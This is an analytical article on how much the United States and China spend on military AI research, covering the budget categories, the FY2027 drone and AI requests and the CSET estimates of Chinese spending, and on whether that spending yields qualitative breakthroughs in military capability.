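# Military research spending on AI by major powers, and whether it buys breakthroughs in military capability

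## What counts as military AI research, and what would count as a breakthrough

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data, or acts without step-by-step human control, and that armed forces use for tasks such as finding targets, steering vehicles or planning operations. The United States, China and other powers have sharply increased their spending on developing it, though the totals are disputed. Governments justify the expense partly by what a rival might gain. The US Department of Defense warned in its 2018 AI strategy that forces without AI in their weapons might struggle against opponents of similar strength, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Whether the money has bought an advantage of that size has to be judged programme by programme, which is hard because "research"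 and "breakthrough" each have several meanings.

### Five uses of the software

The definition of military AI covers both learning and acting alone because a system can do one without the other. A missile that follows hand-written rules acts alone after launch but learns nothing. A program that flags tanks in satellite pictures has learned to recognise them, but a person decides what to do about them. Learning is the newer of the two and works differently from ordinary programming. GAO explains that to teach a model to recognise submarines in video, developers collect a large set of images with the submarines labelled, train the model on them, check its answers, and change the algorithm or the data when it errs. The model's answers are predictions and are never certain. A model that learned to forecast breakdowns from vehicles in the desert may do badly with vehicles elsewhere.

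Armed forces use such software in five broad ways. Perception and target recognition means picking out objects in video, radar or sound, as in the submarine example. Decision support means merging reports from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield and recommending a move, such as where to send troops, which a commander can accept or refuse. Control of vehicles covers aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that steer themselves for part or all of a mission and, at the extreme, weapons that choose and attack a target with no further human action. In cyber operations, the software searches for weaknesses to exploit in an enemy's computer systems or repair in one's own. Administrative uses include GAO's examples of reconciling financial records, predicting maintenance, vetting security clearances and analysing health screenings.

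The same error rate can be harmless in one use and unacceptable in another. An official of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center told GAO that the department cannot rely on low-performing AI in combat, because a faulty model for precision strikes could lead to an attack on a civilian. One weapon may combine several uses. For example, a drone may recognise a vehicle and then steer into it. AI is usually part of a larger programme, so the budget line for an aircraft may include AI work whose cost does not appear separately in any document.

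### From the laboratory to a unit in the field

Most US development money comes from an account called research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E). The Pentagon divides it by kind of work into eight categories, coded 6.1 to 6.8. The Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress's research staff, lists them in a primer. Other accounts pay for buying and running the finished product. The table traces an invented programme, Lookout, which would train the cameras on naval drones to recognise small attack boats.

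| Stage | Account that pays | What happens to Lookout |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | RDT&E, code 6.1 | A university studies how software can learn from few images |
| Applied research | RDT&E, code 6.2 | A navy laboratory tries the method on pictures of ships |
| Advanced technology development | RDT&E, code 6.3 | Engineers demonstrate it on one drone |
| Components and prototypes | RDT&E, code 6.4 | Sailors try several prototypes at sea |
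| System development and demonstration | RDT&E, code 6.5 | A company builds the service version and testers check it |
| Purchase | Procurement | The navy buys 300 sets and gives them to its units |
| Upkeep | Operation and maintenance | Crews train, and technicians repair the sets |
| Upgrade | RDT&E, code 6.7 | Developers retrain the model on a new type of boat |

The table omits two codes, 6.6, which funds management and support, and 6.8, which funds pilot programmes in software and digital technology. Software fits the sequence badly, and AI fits it worst, because people have to keep monitoring and retraining a model after it enters service.

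Fielding means delivering finished sets to the units that will use them, and many projects stall just before this stage. A laboratory with a working prototype under code 6.3 or 6.4 cannot simply buy 300 of them, because the purchase needs procurement money. Officials also cannot move large sums freely. The Senate Appropriations Committee's guidance for fiscal year 2026 included a $15 million threshold for shifting funds. In 2022 GAO found that most of the Pentagon's AI for combat was still in research and development, and Pentagon officials said that AI had the same trouble reaching users that new technologies usually have.

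The upgrade row shows why RDT&E is a poor measure of research. Under the official definition reprinted by the National Academies, code 6.7 covers improvements to systems that are already in service or that the Pentagon has approved for full-rate production. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' chart *Department of Defense research, development, test, and evaluation categorization* labels this work "Not R&D". The three earliest stages, nearest to what a scientist would call research, received only 15 per cent of the RDT&E account in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

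Another source of confusion is that any one programme has several funding figures. Suppose the Pentagon asks Congress for $100 million for Lookout's next year, which is the request. Congress grants $80 million, which is the appropriation. The navy then signs a contract that lets it order up to $500 million of work from a company over five years. That maximum is the contract ceiling, which press releases often call the "potential value". In the first year the navy places a single order under the contract, for $30 million. This is the obligation, the amount the government has committed to pay. All four figures are correct, but the largest is almost seventeen times the smallest. If the navy kept ordering at the same rate for all five years, it would commit $150 million, less than a third of the ceiling.

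Such gaps are routine. The Pentagon began fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion in appropriations that were still valid but not yet obligated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. Some defence money also comes from outside the annual appropriations, through reconciliation, a type of law that a majority party can pass without the other party's votes. Budget documents list this money as mandatory funding, and including it can greatly change the total.

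### What would count as a breakthrough

Most improvements in weapons are incremental, letting a force do an existing task somewhat better, faster or more cheaply. Greenwalt (2025), in *Developing a Model of National Security Innovation*, argues that this has been the main American method since the early 1970s, and cites the M-1 tank, the Apache helicopter and the F-16 fighter, which the Pentagon has repeatedly upgraded without replacing their basic concept. A qualitative breakthrough gives a force a new ability, or changes speed, cost or scale so much that the force has to organise itself or fight differently. The line between the two is hard to draw, and scholars of war have drawn it in different places.

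In his 1994 essay *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest, the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich set a high bar for a military revolution. It requires four elements: new technology, military systems that incorporate it, new ways of operating, and changes in organisation. Together they must alter the character of war and dramatically raise the effectiveness of armed forces, often by a factor of ten or more. His clearest example is 1940, when Germany defeated France in six weeks. He writes that British and French armoured forces were about equal to Germany's in size and quality, and that both sides had modern aircraft and radios, but only the Germans had worked out how to use them together and built the units to do it. Adoption means the training, data, organisation and doctrine that a force needs before a technology changes how it fights. On Krepinevich's account, a country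 can buy all the technology and still miss the revolution if it neglects adoption.

Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, two political scientists, use a much looser test. They define military innovation as a change in the conduct of war that is meant to increase a military's power, as quoted in The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022). Their example is the aircraft carrier. Britain had the ship in 1917, but the innovation came between the wars, when naval officers began to treat it as a mobile airfield instead of a spotter for battleships. The definition depends on the purpose of a change and sets no minimum size, so a reorganisation that fails in battle can still be an innovation, whereas Krepinevich's revolutions are by definition successful.

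Hundley's *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (RAND, 1999) proposed a third test. A "revolution in military affairs", the term American planners preferred by then, either makes a core skill of a dominant force obsolete or creates a new core skill in a new dimension of warfare. Aircraft carriers, for example, made the battleship fleets' skill at accurate long-range gunfire obsolete. Hundley considered this definition logically similar to Krepinevich's, but the two definitions classify some cases differently. Hundley counts the machine gun as a revolution because it ended the manoeuvring of massed infantry in the open, while Krepinevich treats it as one of several refinements in a revolution that railways, telegraphs and rifled guns had begun decades earlier. They also disagree about the Gulf War of 1991. Hundley lists the American use of stealth aircraft and precision-guided bombs there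 among his examples of a revolution's immediate rewards. Krepinevich saw only a preview of a revolution, since the Americans had neither new doctrine nor new kinds of unit and had dropped about as many laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia in 1972.

All these definitions work best for a single weapon with a recognisable arrival. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, object that the deepest changes come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have no such moment. Over many decades, electricity reached armed forces through radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and fire control, and made the factories behind them more productive. Yet a systematic review of 60 cases of military innovation does not mention it. If AI resembles electricity, as Ding and Dafoe think plausible, a search for one decisive AI weapon could miss the transformation while it happens. The objection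 is serious, but it is very hard to show that a change which is always gradual and everywhere is absent, and a government could use the argument to defend almost any spending. For judging a particular programme, the tests of Krepinevich and Hundley are more useful, which are whether the force that had it fought or organised differently and whether an established skill on the other side lost its value.

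The size of a gain is also separate from how long it lasts. A gain is cumulative if later advances build on it, so that the advantage grows and the opponent's response does not cancel it. A breakthrough may not be cumulative. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship armed entirely with big guns, in 1906 to make every other battleship obsolete, but by 1910 German shipbuilding had already offset part of the lead. Small improvements may also be cumulative, as in the slow spread of electricity. The strategist Colin Gray argues that every revolutionary change in warfare is eventually more or less neutralised by some antidote. If he is right, no gain is permanent, but gains can still differ in how long they last and whether later advances depend on them.

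### Five questions for every programme

Five questions follow from these definitions, and they apply equally to programmes their sponsors celebrate and those they have quietly dropped.

1. How much money and time went in? Time matters as much as money. By Hundley's account the US Navy needed almost three decades from its first experiments with aircraft to mature carrier warfare, so a young programme with little to show may simply be young. He also reckons that there are probably as many failed revolutions as successful ones, among them the nuclear-powered aircraft.

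2. What gain did anyone measure, and against what baseline? "Twice as fast" means little until one knows what it is faster than. An Army publication that GAO cites sets a sensible bar for software that translates intelligence documents: it should reach an agreed accuracy and outperform the analysts who normally do the work.

3. Did the gain appear in a trial or in combat? Greenwalt dismisses most prototypes as evidence of innovation and counts only those that troops can operate and, if necessary, take into battle. A writer in Military Strategy Magazine is stricter and accepts only combat. Krepinevich would not go that far, since navies accepted steel ships and every major power accepted nuclear weapons as revolutionary without waiting for a war to prove it.

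4. How quickly did opponents respond? A countermeasure is a change in equipment or tactics that reduces a weapon's effect. Krepinevich finds that since Napoleon's time the major powers have usually copied or offset one another's advances fairly fast, although a short lead can be enough to win a war, as in 1940.

5. Did later work build on it? The answer separates a lasting line of development from a one-off success, and it often takes years to become clear.

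Siege artillery, a long-settled case outside AI, shows how the answers combine. The facts here come from Krepinevich. Cannon appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers around 1330, but they changed little for almost a century. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on traditional equipment. The baseline is the older kind of siege, in which a city usually held out until its supplies ran low. In the 1420s far more cities began to surrender because guns had wrecked their defences, and an Italian observer wrote that artillery could "do in a few hours what . . . used to take days". The change came from longer barrels, better powder and a fall of about a third in the price of a cannon. All of this happened in war, so there is no doubt about the third question.

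Defenders first responded by leaving their castles and fighting in the open. Then, in the sixteenth century, engineers developed the *trace italienne*, a fortress with low, thick walls and projecting bastions that usually took months or even years to capture. The attacker's advantage had lasted roughly a century against opponents who could afford the new walls, and it lasted longer against those who could not. Guns were also adapted for use at sea. The French mounted cannon on sailing ships in 1494, and by 1650 the warship had changed from a floating garrison into an artillery platform. Siege guns were a qualitative breakthrough by any of the definitions, because they changed how armies fought and made castles obsolete. The evidence for cumulative gain is mixed, because gun-making advanced for centuries but the quick success against fortified towns that the French crown had paid for largely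 disappeared.

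## How much the United States spends, and why the totals disagree

The United States has no single account for military AI, because most of the work is part of larger programmes. Totals therefore depend on which items people include and how much of each, and one count has been almost six times another for the same year. The fiscal year can also mislead, because it runs from October to September and takes its name from the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

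### Keywords, labels and inventories

The Congressional Research Service put the Pentagon's unclassified investment in AI at just over $600 million in fiscal 2016. Stanford University's 2021 *AI Index* lists two totals for fiscal 2021. Searching the Pentagon's research budget requests for AI-related keywords gives $5.0 billion, while the Pentagon's own figure for AI is $841 million.

Most of the gap arises because the counts differ on how much of a project to include as AI spending. If the navy requested $100 million for drones, including $8 million for software that recognises boats, a keyword search that found "machine learning" in the description would count the full $100 million. The department might count $8 million, or nothing if the navy had filed the project under sensors. Keyword searches also miss AI projects whose descriptions leave out the search terms. In fiscal 2021 the Pentagon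 requested another $1.7 billion under a separate heading, autonomy. That brings its own total to about $2.5 billion, still only half the keyword count. Its AI figure reached $1.8 billion in the fiscal 2024 request, though such figures can rise simply because officials apply the AI label more often.

Congress asked the Pentagon for an inventory of its AI projects, which GAO reviewed in 2022. The first version, from 2021, listed 685 unclassified projects funded from the department's research and procurement accounts. Officials left classified projects, and those funded from the operation and maintenance account, for later phases. GAO found that the department had no overall plan with milestones for finishing the inventory and recommended that it write one. Even a complete inventory would be a poor measure of spending, since a small study and a large programme each count as one project.

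When a command buys a licence for a finished commercial product, the cost normally goes to operation and maintenance, alongside fuel and repairs, because nothing is being developed. Research totals therefore leave it out. If a laboratory spends the same sum writing a worse program of its own, the research figures include all of it. As the armed forces rent more commercial models instead of building their own, research spending becomes a less reliable measure of how much AI they use.

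### Counting contracts

Contracts let researchers measure AI spending without relying on budget labels, because they record what the government has promised to pay. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) collected every new federal contract whose description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This search, their third, found 1,743 contracts, under which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion. Their potential value was $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion.

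Obligations amounted to only 8 per cent of the larger figure, which is the contracts' potential value. The largest share of that value is in contracts that price each order separately, and an agency can stop ordering at any time. The $7.2 billion is a much better guide to actual spending, but it covers all agencies, and the published text does not give the military's share separately.

The growth rates also need correcting, because the three batches cover periods of different lengths. The first ran from October 2016 to January 2022, the next to September 2023 and the latest to March 2026, or roughly 63, 20 and 30 months. Obligations rose from $261 million to $675 million to $7.2 billion, and the study reports the last increase as 966 per cent, or nearly elevenfold. Averaged over each period, annual obligations rose from about $50 million to $400 million to $2.9 billion, which makes the last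 increase about sevenfold.

A text search also catches broad computing contracts that mention AI in passing and misses self-steering boats if their descriptions mention only autonomy. The study puts 98 per cent of the money in two business categories, one for professional and technical services and one for information. That would be consistent with a search that finds software and consulting but few drones, although many of the contracts had no category yet. Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. It lists 657 Defense Department contracts in the 2024 batch, which contained only 489 in all, perhaps because one number is cumulative. The sums it prints for the two leading categories also come to well under $1 billion, although the reported total is $7.2 billion. The upward trend is hard to doubt, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

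The table lists these counts alongside the Pentagon's requests for fiscal 2026 and 2027. Two rows cover the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon created in 2025 to develop and field large numbers of uncrewed systems.

| Figure | Who counted | What it includes | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over $0.6 billion, fiscal 2016 | Congressional Research Service | Unclassified AI work | Reported investment |
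| $5.0 billion, fiscal 2021 | *AI Index*, from a keyword search | Research items with AI terms in their descriptions | Requested |
| $0.84 billion, fiscal 2021 | Pentagon | Items the department itself labelled AI | Requested |
| $1.8 billion, fiscal 2024 | Pentagon | Items the department itself labelled AI | Requested |
| $7.2 billion, September 2023 to March 2026 | Denford and colleagues | Contracts mentioning AI, all agencies | Obligated |
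| $91.8 billion, September 2023 to March 2026 | Denford and colleagues | The same contracts | Contract ceilings |
| $13.4 billion, fiscal 2026 | Pentagon | Autonomous systems, vehicles included | Requested |
| $0.23 billion, fiscal 2026 | Pentagon | The DAWG alone | Received |
| $58.5 billion, fiscal 2027 | Pentagon | AI, computing centres and command networks | Requested, $46.0 billion of it mandatory |
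| $54.6 billion, fiscal 2027 | Pentagon | The DAWG alone | Requested, $53.6 billion of it mandatory |

### The fiscal 2027 request

The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request was the first to give autonomy and AI a separate line. It asked for $13.4 billion, plus $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Most of the $13.4 billion was for vehicles. A partial breakdown by Griffin (2026) assigns $9.4 billion to uncrewed aircraft and only $1.2 billion to AI integration, but it comes from a website about research grants and is a weak source.

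The next request, made in April 2026, was far larger at $1.45 trillion. The department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, asked for $1.1 trillion of this as discretionary money, which Congress grants in yearly appropriations acts, and $350 billion as mandatory money, sought through reconciliation. Almost all the new spending on drones and AI was in the mandatory part. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) has a four-item, $102.5 billion chapter on "next generation technology and autonomy".

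The largest item is Drone Dominance, at $53.6 billion. Only $16.9 billion of that is for buying uncrewed vehicles for use in the air, on land, on the sea surface or under water. Another $14.4 billion is for defending against enemy drones and would extend protection to more than 250 sites. A logistics network of leased sites and thousands of container platforms takes $13.5 billion, and training, staff and exercises take $4.3 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion is for software and interfaces that would let many machines work together under one commander, which is the part closest to AI in the strict sense. The department describes the whole sum as a multi-year investment, so it would not spend all of it in fiscal 2027 even if Congress approved the full amount.

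The $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure" would buy computing power. The department says its commands have wasted money by buying, piecemeal, clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. It wants shared, government-owned centres, regional centres beside military headquarters, and smaller units in containers for use near the front. The plan also covers some facilities that contractors would own and run. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", which is classified; the department says only that it will speed up "disruptive capabilities". The remaining $0.5 billion is for pace-setting projects, which are meant to show quick results in automating cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance.

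These amounts appear under several other totals. DefenseScoop reported that the DAWG's budget would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, while the mandatory overview gives $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) explains the difference. The department put the entire Drone Dominance request on the DAWG's research line, including the money for logistics and counter-drone defences, and asked for another $1.0 billion for the DAWG in the ordinary budget, which brings the total to $54.6 billion. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the armed services, rather than the DAWG, would carry out many of the programmes.

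A third figure, $54.0 billion, is close to the others but covers different spending. In the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), it is the total for all autonomous and remotely operated vehicles across the department, including $39.2 billion from Drone Dominance but no counter-drone money. The book counts counter-drone work separately, at $20.6 billion, of which $14.4 billion comes from Drone Dominance. The two total $74.6 billion. The briefing slides, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), also give a total of just over $74 billion, but they list the $20.6 billion as "other" autonomous systems on top of Drone Dominance. The slide is probably mislabelled, because Hurst told reporters that the amount outside Drone Dominance was $21 billion, which agrees with the overview book.

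Requests for autonomous vehicles rose from $13.4 billion the year before to $54.0 billion, about four times as much, and requests for counter-drone work rose from $3.1 billion to $20.6 billion, more than six times as much. Comparing the two categories separately is fairer than comparing $53.6 billion with $13.4 billion, because only the larger figure includes counter-drone spending.

The department's headline figure for AI, $58.5 billion, includes the $46.0 billion for computing and $6.8 billion for putting existing AI, some of it commercial, into weapons and office work. Another $2.3 billion is for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, two systems that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Research and development of new AI methods accounts for $2.2 billion, less than 4 per cent of the total. The Congressional Research Service lists only $29.5 billion for the computing plan,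 which it calls the Artificial Intelligence Arsenal, because its table includes only one procurement line. The remaining $16.5 billion is in two budget lines of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks: $4.2 billion in procurement and $12.3 billion in operation and maintenance.

### Minerals in the research account

The research total, RDT&E, excludes all $46.0 billion for computing, the biggest AI purchase in the request, but includes a great deal that has nothing to do with AI, or with research. The mandatory request contains $100.5 billion of "defence-wide" RDT&E, meaning money that belongs to no single armed service, and the department's list of budget lines shows what it covers.

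| Item | Billions of dollars | RDT&E code |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | 6.4 |
| Critical minerals | 24.3 | 6.7 |
| Other industrial capacity | 16.3 | 6.7 |
| AI-enabled deterrence (classified) | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| AI pace-setting projects | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Everything else, mainly weapons development and procurement reform | 3.4 | Various |
| Total | 100.5 | |

The two industrial items come to $40.6 billion and belong to one programme, Industrial Base Analysis and Sustainment. Its managers would use the money to expand supplies of rare earths and other minerals, stabilise the firms that make parts for rocket motors, train workers and bring chemical production back to the United States. These aims are industrial policy, though they may be sensible for a country worried about depending on Chinese mines. The programme has the code 6.7, the upgrade category that government statisticians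 leave out of R&D.

The drone money is a less clear case. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs resources for the Joint Staff, defended the use of research funds in comments to DefenseScoop. He argued that drones now evolve within weeks, so the department would be buying small lots of improving designs, not one fixed model for years. That reasonably describes how a force might buy attack drones, but it is harder to apply to leased storage sites or the fixed defences around a base.

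Only about $7.4 billion, or 7 per cent of the $100.5 billion, is left for AI development in the ordinary sense, even counting all of the $4.5 billion for collaborative software, the classified $2.4 billion and the pace-setting projects. That is a generous estimate, because nobody outside the classified programme can tell how much of it is research. Early-stage science receives only about $0.5 billion of the account, all of it in code 6.3 (advanced technology development), with none in 6.1 (basic research) or 6.2 (applied research).

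The same request would cut funding for those two earliest stages by a fifth. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), the official list of research lines, has basic research falling from $2.40 billion to $2.14 billion and applied research from $7.94 billion to $6.09 billion. The Army's applied research would take the largest cut, $1.3 billion, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. The whole department would have about a third as much for both stages as the request puts into critical minerals through the research account.

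The department's explanation in its overview book is that it moved $1.5 billion out of research that was performing badly or had no specific defence use, and that one-off mandatory money in fiscal 2026 had let it start some work early. The budget tables support part of this, since $0.78 billion of that year's applied research funding came from the 2025 reconciliation law. Excluding that money, the cut to applied research would be 15 per cent instead of 23.

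The fall also partly reflects what Congress did the year before. The administration requested only $6.02 billion for applied research in the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2025), but Congress provided $7.94 billion. Compared with that year's request, the new request is slightly higher for applied research and 5 per cent lower for basic research. The cuts reflect the administration's preferences, and laboratories may not bear them in full because Congress may add money again.

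Official statisticians have long allowed for the fact that not all RDT&E money goes to R&D. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation* counts $86.0 billion of the $141.2 billion proposed for fiscal 2026 as R&D, or 61 per cent. Applying the same rule to fiscal 2027 would remove the $40.6 billion for minerals and industry. Without that adjustment, a chart of RDT&E would show the largest increase in American military research in decades, in a year when the request for basic research fell.

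### What Congress did

Congress funds defence in two steps. An authorisation act sets policy and recommends amounts, and an appropriations act supplies the money. The $350 billion depended on a separate reconciliation law, which was risky from the start. Some members supported this approach, but Ken Calvert, the Republican who chaired the House defence appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials in April that priority needs belonged in the ordinary budget or a supplemental request. MeriTalk reports that the House Appropriations Committee later described the funding plan as "risky and uncoordinated".

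The regular defence bills moved ahead without the mandatory money. According to the Congressional Research Service, by 3 September 2026 the House had passed an authorisation bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version, and the House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill. All three would give the DAWG the $1.0 billion in the discretionary request, and none includes money for the Artificial Intelligence Arsenal. The Senate committee's bill would also restrict the DAWG's funds and the defence secretary's travel budget until the department submits reports that earlier laws require.

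By June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had said that without reconciliation the department would face trade-offs between its most expensive weapons and cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

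Republican appropriators in the Senate published a defence bill in mid-November that would move nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into regular appropriations. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for the DAWG as part of that sum. If that comes on top of the $1.0 billion already in the discretionary request, the DAWG would have $4.0 billion, almost eighteen times its fiscal 2026 budget but only about 7 per cent of what the administration wanted. The bill's total is almost identical to the discretionary request, so the committee had to make room for the added items, partly by paying for several ships in instalments.

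The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives three reasons against relying on reconciliation money. Companies invest in new factories when they expect steady orders, which a one-time grant does not assure. Programmes that depend on reconciliation money are also not extended automatically when Congress funds the government with a temporary bill. Finally, the Pentagon has been slow to obligate the money. Almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law gave defence about $152 billion, it had obligated only half. That is awkward for an administration that justified the new drone request by the need for speed, though the delay is partly a result of the flexibility that officials said they wanted.

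The Senate figures are not law either. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a draft for use in committee, and the Senate had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 by 24 November, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin. Democrats won control of Congress in that month's midterm elections, so from January 2027 Republicans could no longer pass a reconciliation law by themselves.

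President Trump said in early December that his $1.5 trillion defence request "cannot be cut!", according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The House and Senate had not yet agreed on overall spending levels. On 5 December his budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that the administration was no longer considering reconciliation for the following year. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* adds that he still hoped to reach the full total through "different vehicles" but had no settled plan.

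Meanwhile the government was running on a stopgap law that held most spending near fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December. Such laws normally bar new programmes, so on 23 November the White House asked Congress for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes. These included missiles, submarines, a new battleship and some counter-drone work (Rosenberg 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). The White House said it would request more exceptions. Without one, the DAWG could expect funding at roughly its fiscal 2026 rate of $225.9 million a year. Joe Courtney, a Democratic congressman, predicted on 5 December that negotiators would extend the stopgap into March 2027 with exceptions for urgent needs (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*).

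## Estimating what China spends, and what its purchases show

China publishes no budget for military AI. Each March the government announces a single total for defence, which for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.7 billion). In some years it also reports to the United Nations how much went to personnel, to training and maintenance, and to equipment. Equipment took 42.4 per cent in 2024, the highest share on record, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. These figures do not separate software from other equipment. Researchers abroad therefore work from the tenders and contract notices that China's military (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and state-owned arms companies post online.

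### The $1.6 billion estimate

The most quoted estimate of Chinese military AI spending, more than $1.6 billion a year, comes from *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers reached it in four steps.

1. They collected 66,207 procurement notices from April to November 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced equipment contracts, and 18,354 of those contracts were public.
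2. They searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm". This produced 523 matches. They discarded 180 that had little to do with AI, because "learning", for instance, also picks up military education. That left 343.
3. They divided 343 by 18,354, which gives 1.9 per cent.
4. They estimated the equipment budget. The PLA had spent 41 per cent of its money on equipment in 2017, the last year with data at the time, and the same share of the official 2021 budget of $209 billion is about $86 billion. Multiplying by 1.9 per cent gives $1.6 billion.

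The last step assumes that AI's share of the money equals its share of the contracts. The AI contracts were small. The 205 of the 343 that listed a price averaged about $240,000 and totalled $49 million. (The report prints the total in yuan as 3.5 billion, apparently a misprint for 0.35 billion.) If the other contracts, which ranged from toilet seats to finished combat drones, were larger on average, AI's share of the money was below 1.9 per cent.

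Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a floor, but actual spending could be lower if the public AI contracts were unusually cheap. They argue that the costliest AI projects are probably secret, and that the notices mostly miss research budgets, which would hold more AI money than purchases of finished products. Both reasons are plausible, and nearly a quarter of all the notices they collected were confidential or secret.

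The share also depends on whose contracts are counted. The PLA's service branches signed only 3,726 of the 18,354 contracts, and arms companies, research institutes and regional commands signed the rest. About one in 20 of the service branches' contracts involved AI. The table shows the annual total, in billions of dollars, at that share, at the original 1.9 per cent and at 1 per cent, which would be roughly right if AI contracts were worth half as much as the average contract.

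| Equipment budget | 1 per cent | 1.9 per cent | 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $86 billion, the 2021 assumption | 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| $117 billion, 42.4 per cent of the official 2026 budget | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| $158 billion, a consultancy's estimate for 2024 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 |

The largest estimate is about nine times the smallest. Using the highest equipment budget instead of the lowest almost doubles the estimate, while raising the AI share from 1 to 5 per cent multiplies it by five. A better sample of what the PLA buys would therefore help more than a better estimate of China's whole defence budget.

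The figure is also old. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* still quoted it in 2026, six years after the contracts it is based on. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated Chinese spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion and concluded that it was roughly equal to American spending in 2020. But their Chinese count includes autonomous vehicles, and the American figures they cite for AI and autonomous systems together come to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion. On that basis China was spending a little over half as much as the United States, and American budget requests have since grown many times over.

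### Later samples

Two further CSET studies use notices from 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards. The 2,090 that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, close to the 2020 average. The number of awards made from May to December rose by 20 per cent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024 (the study gives the increase as 16 per cent), and their value rose by 12.5 per cent. Full years cannot be compared because a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023 is missing.

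If the unpriced contracts were as large as the priced ones, the whole sample would be worth about $730 million over two years, or $365 million a year. That is less than a quarter of the $1.6 billion a year estimated in 2021. Either most of the PLA's AI money passes through secret contracts and larger programmes, or the 2021 estimate was too high, and the public record does not show which.

The study is more informative about who sells AI to the PLA. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that report no state ownership. These companies together won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. But 11 of the top 15 individual winners were state-owned companies or research bodies with defence ties, including the electronics group CETC and the arms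 maker Norinco.

Chinese leaders hoped to attract such newcomers through military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. Deng Xiaoping introduced an earlier version in 1978, which encouraged arms companies to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence plans, partly to give the inefficient state arms companies some competition. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the policy had caused the spread of new suppliers. Many of the private companies probably have undisclosed ties to the state.

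Contract awards reveal little about what the buyer wanted, so for *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, in which PLA units describe a need and invite bids. Most of those they examined had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. From this, they infer that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes. Public notices would give that impression even if the PLA had larger secret programmes, but they do show how the open part of the market works.

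Many of the requests were for decision-support tools. One unit wanted software to predict how certain kinds of events would develop, and another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others asked for ways to find American ships and submarines, or to make and detect deepfakes. The study covers command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and largely leaves robots and autonomous vehicles to later work. The requests are no longer online, and the authors don't link to them because they consider them sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check the study's interpretation.

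A request for bids also shows only that the PLA wanted something. In November 2024, the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them (Taipei Times, 2025).

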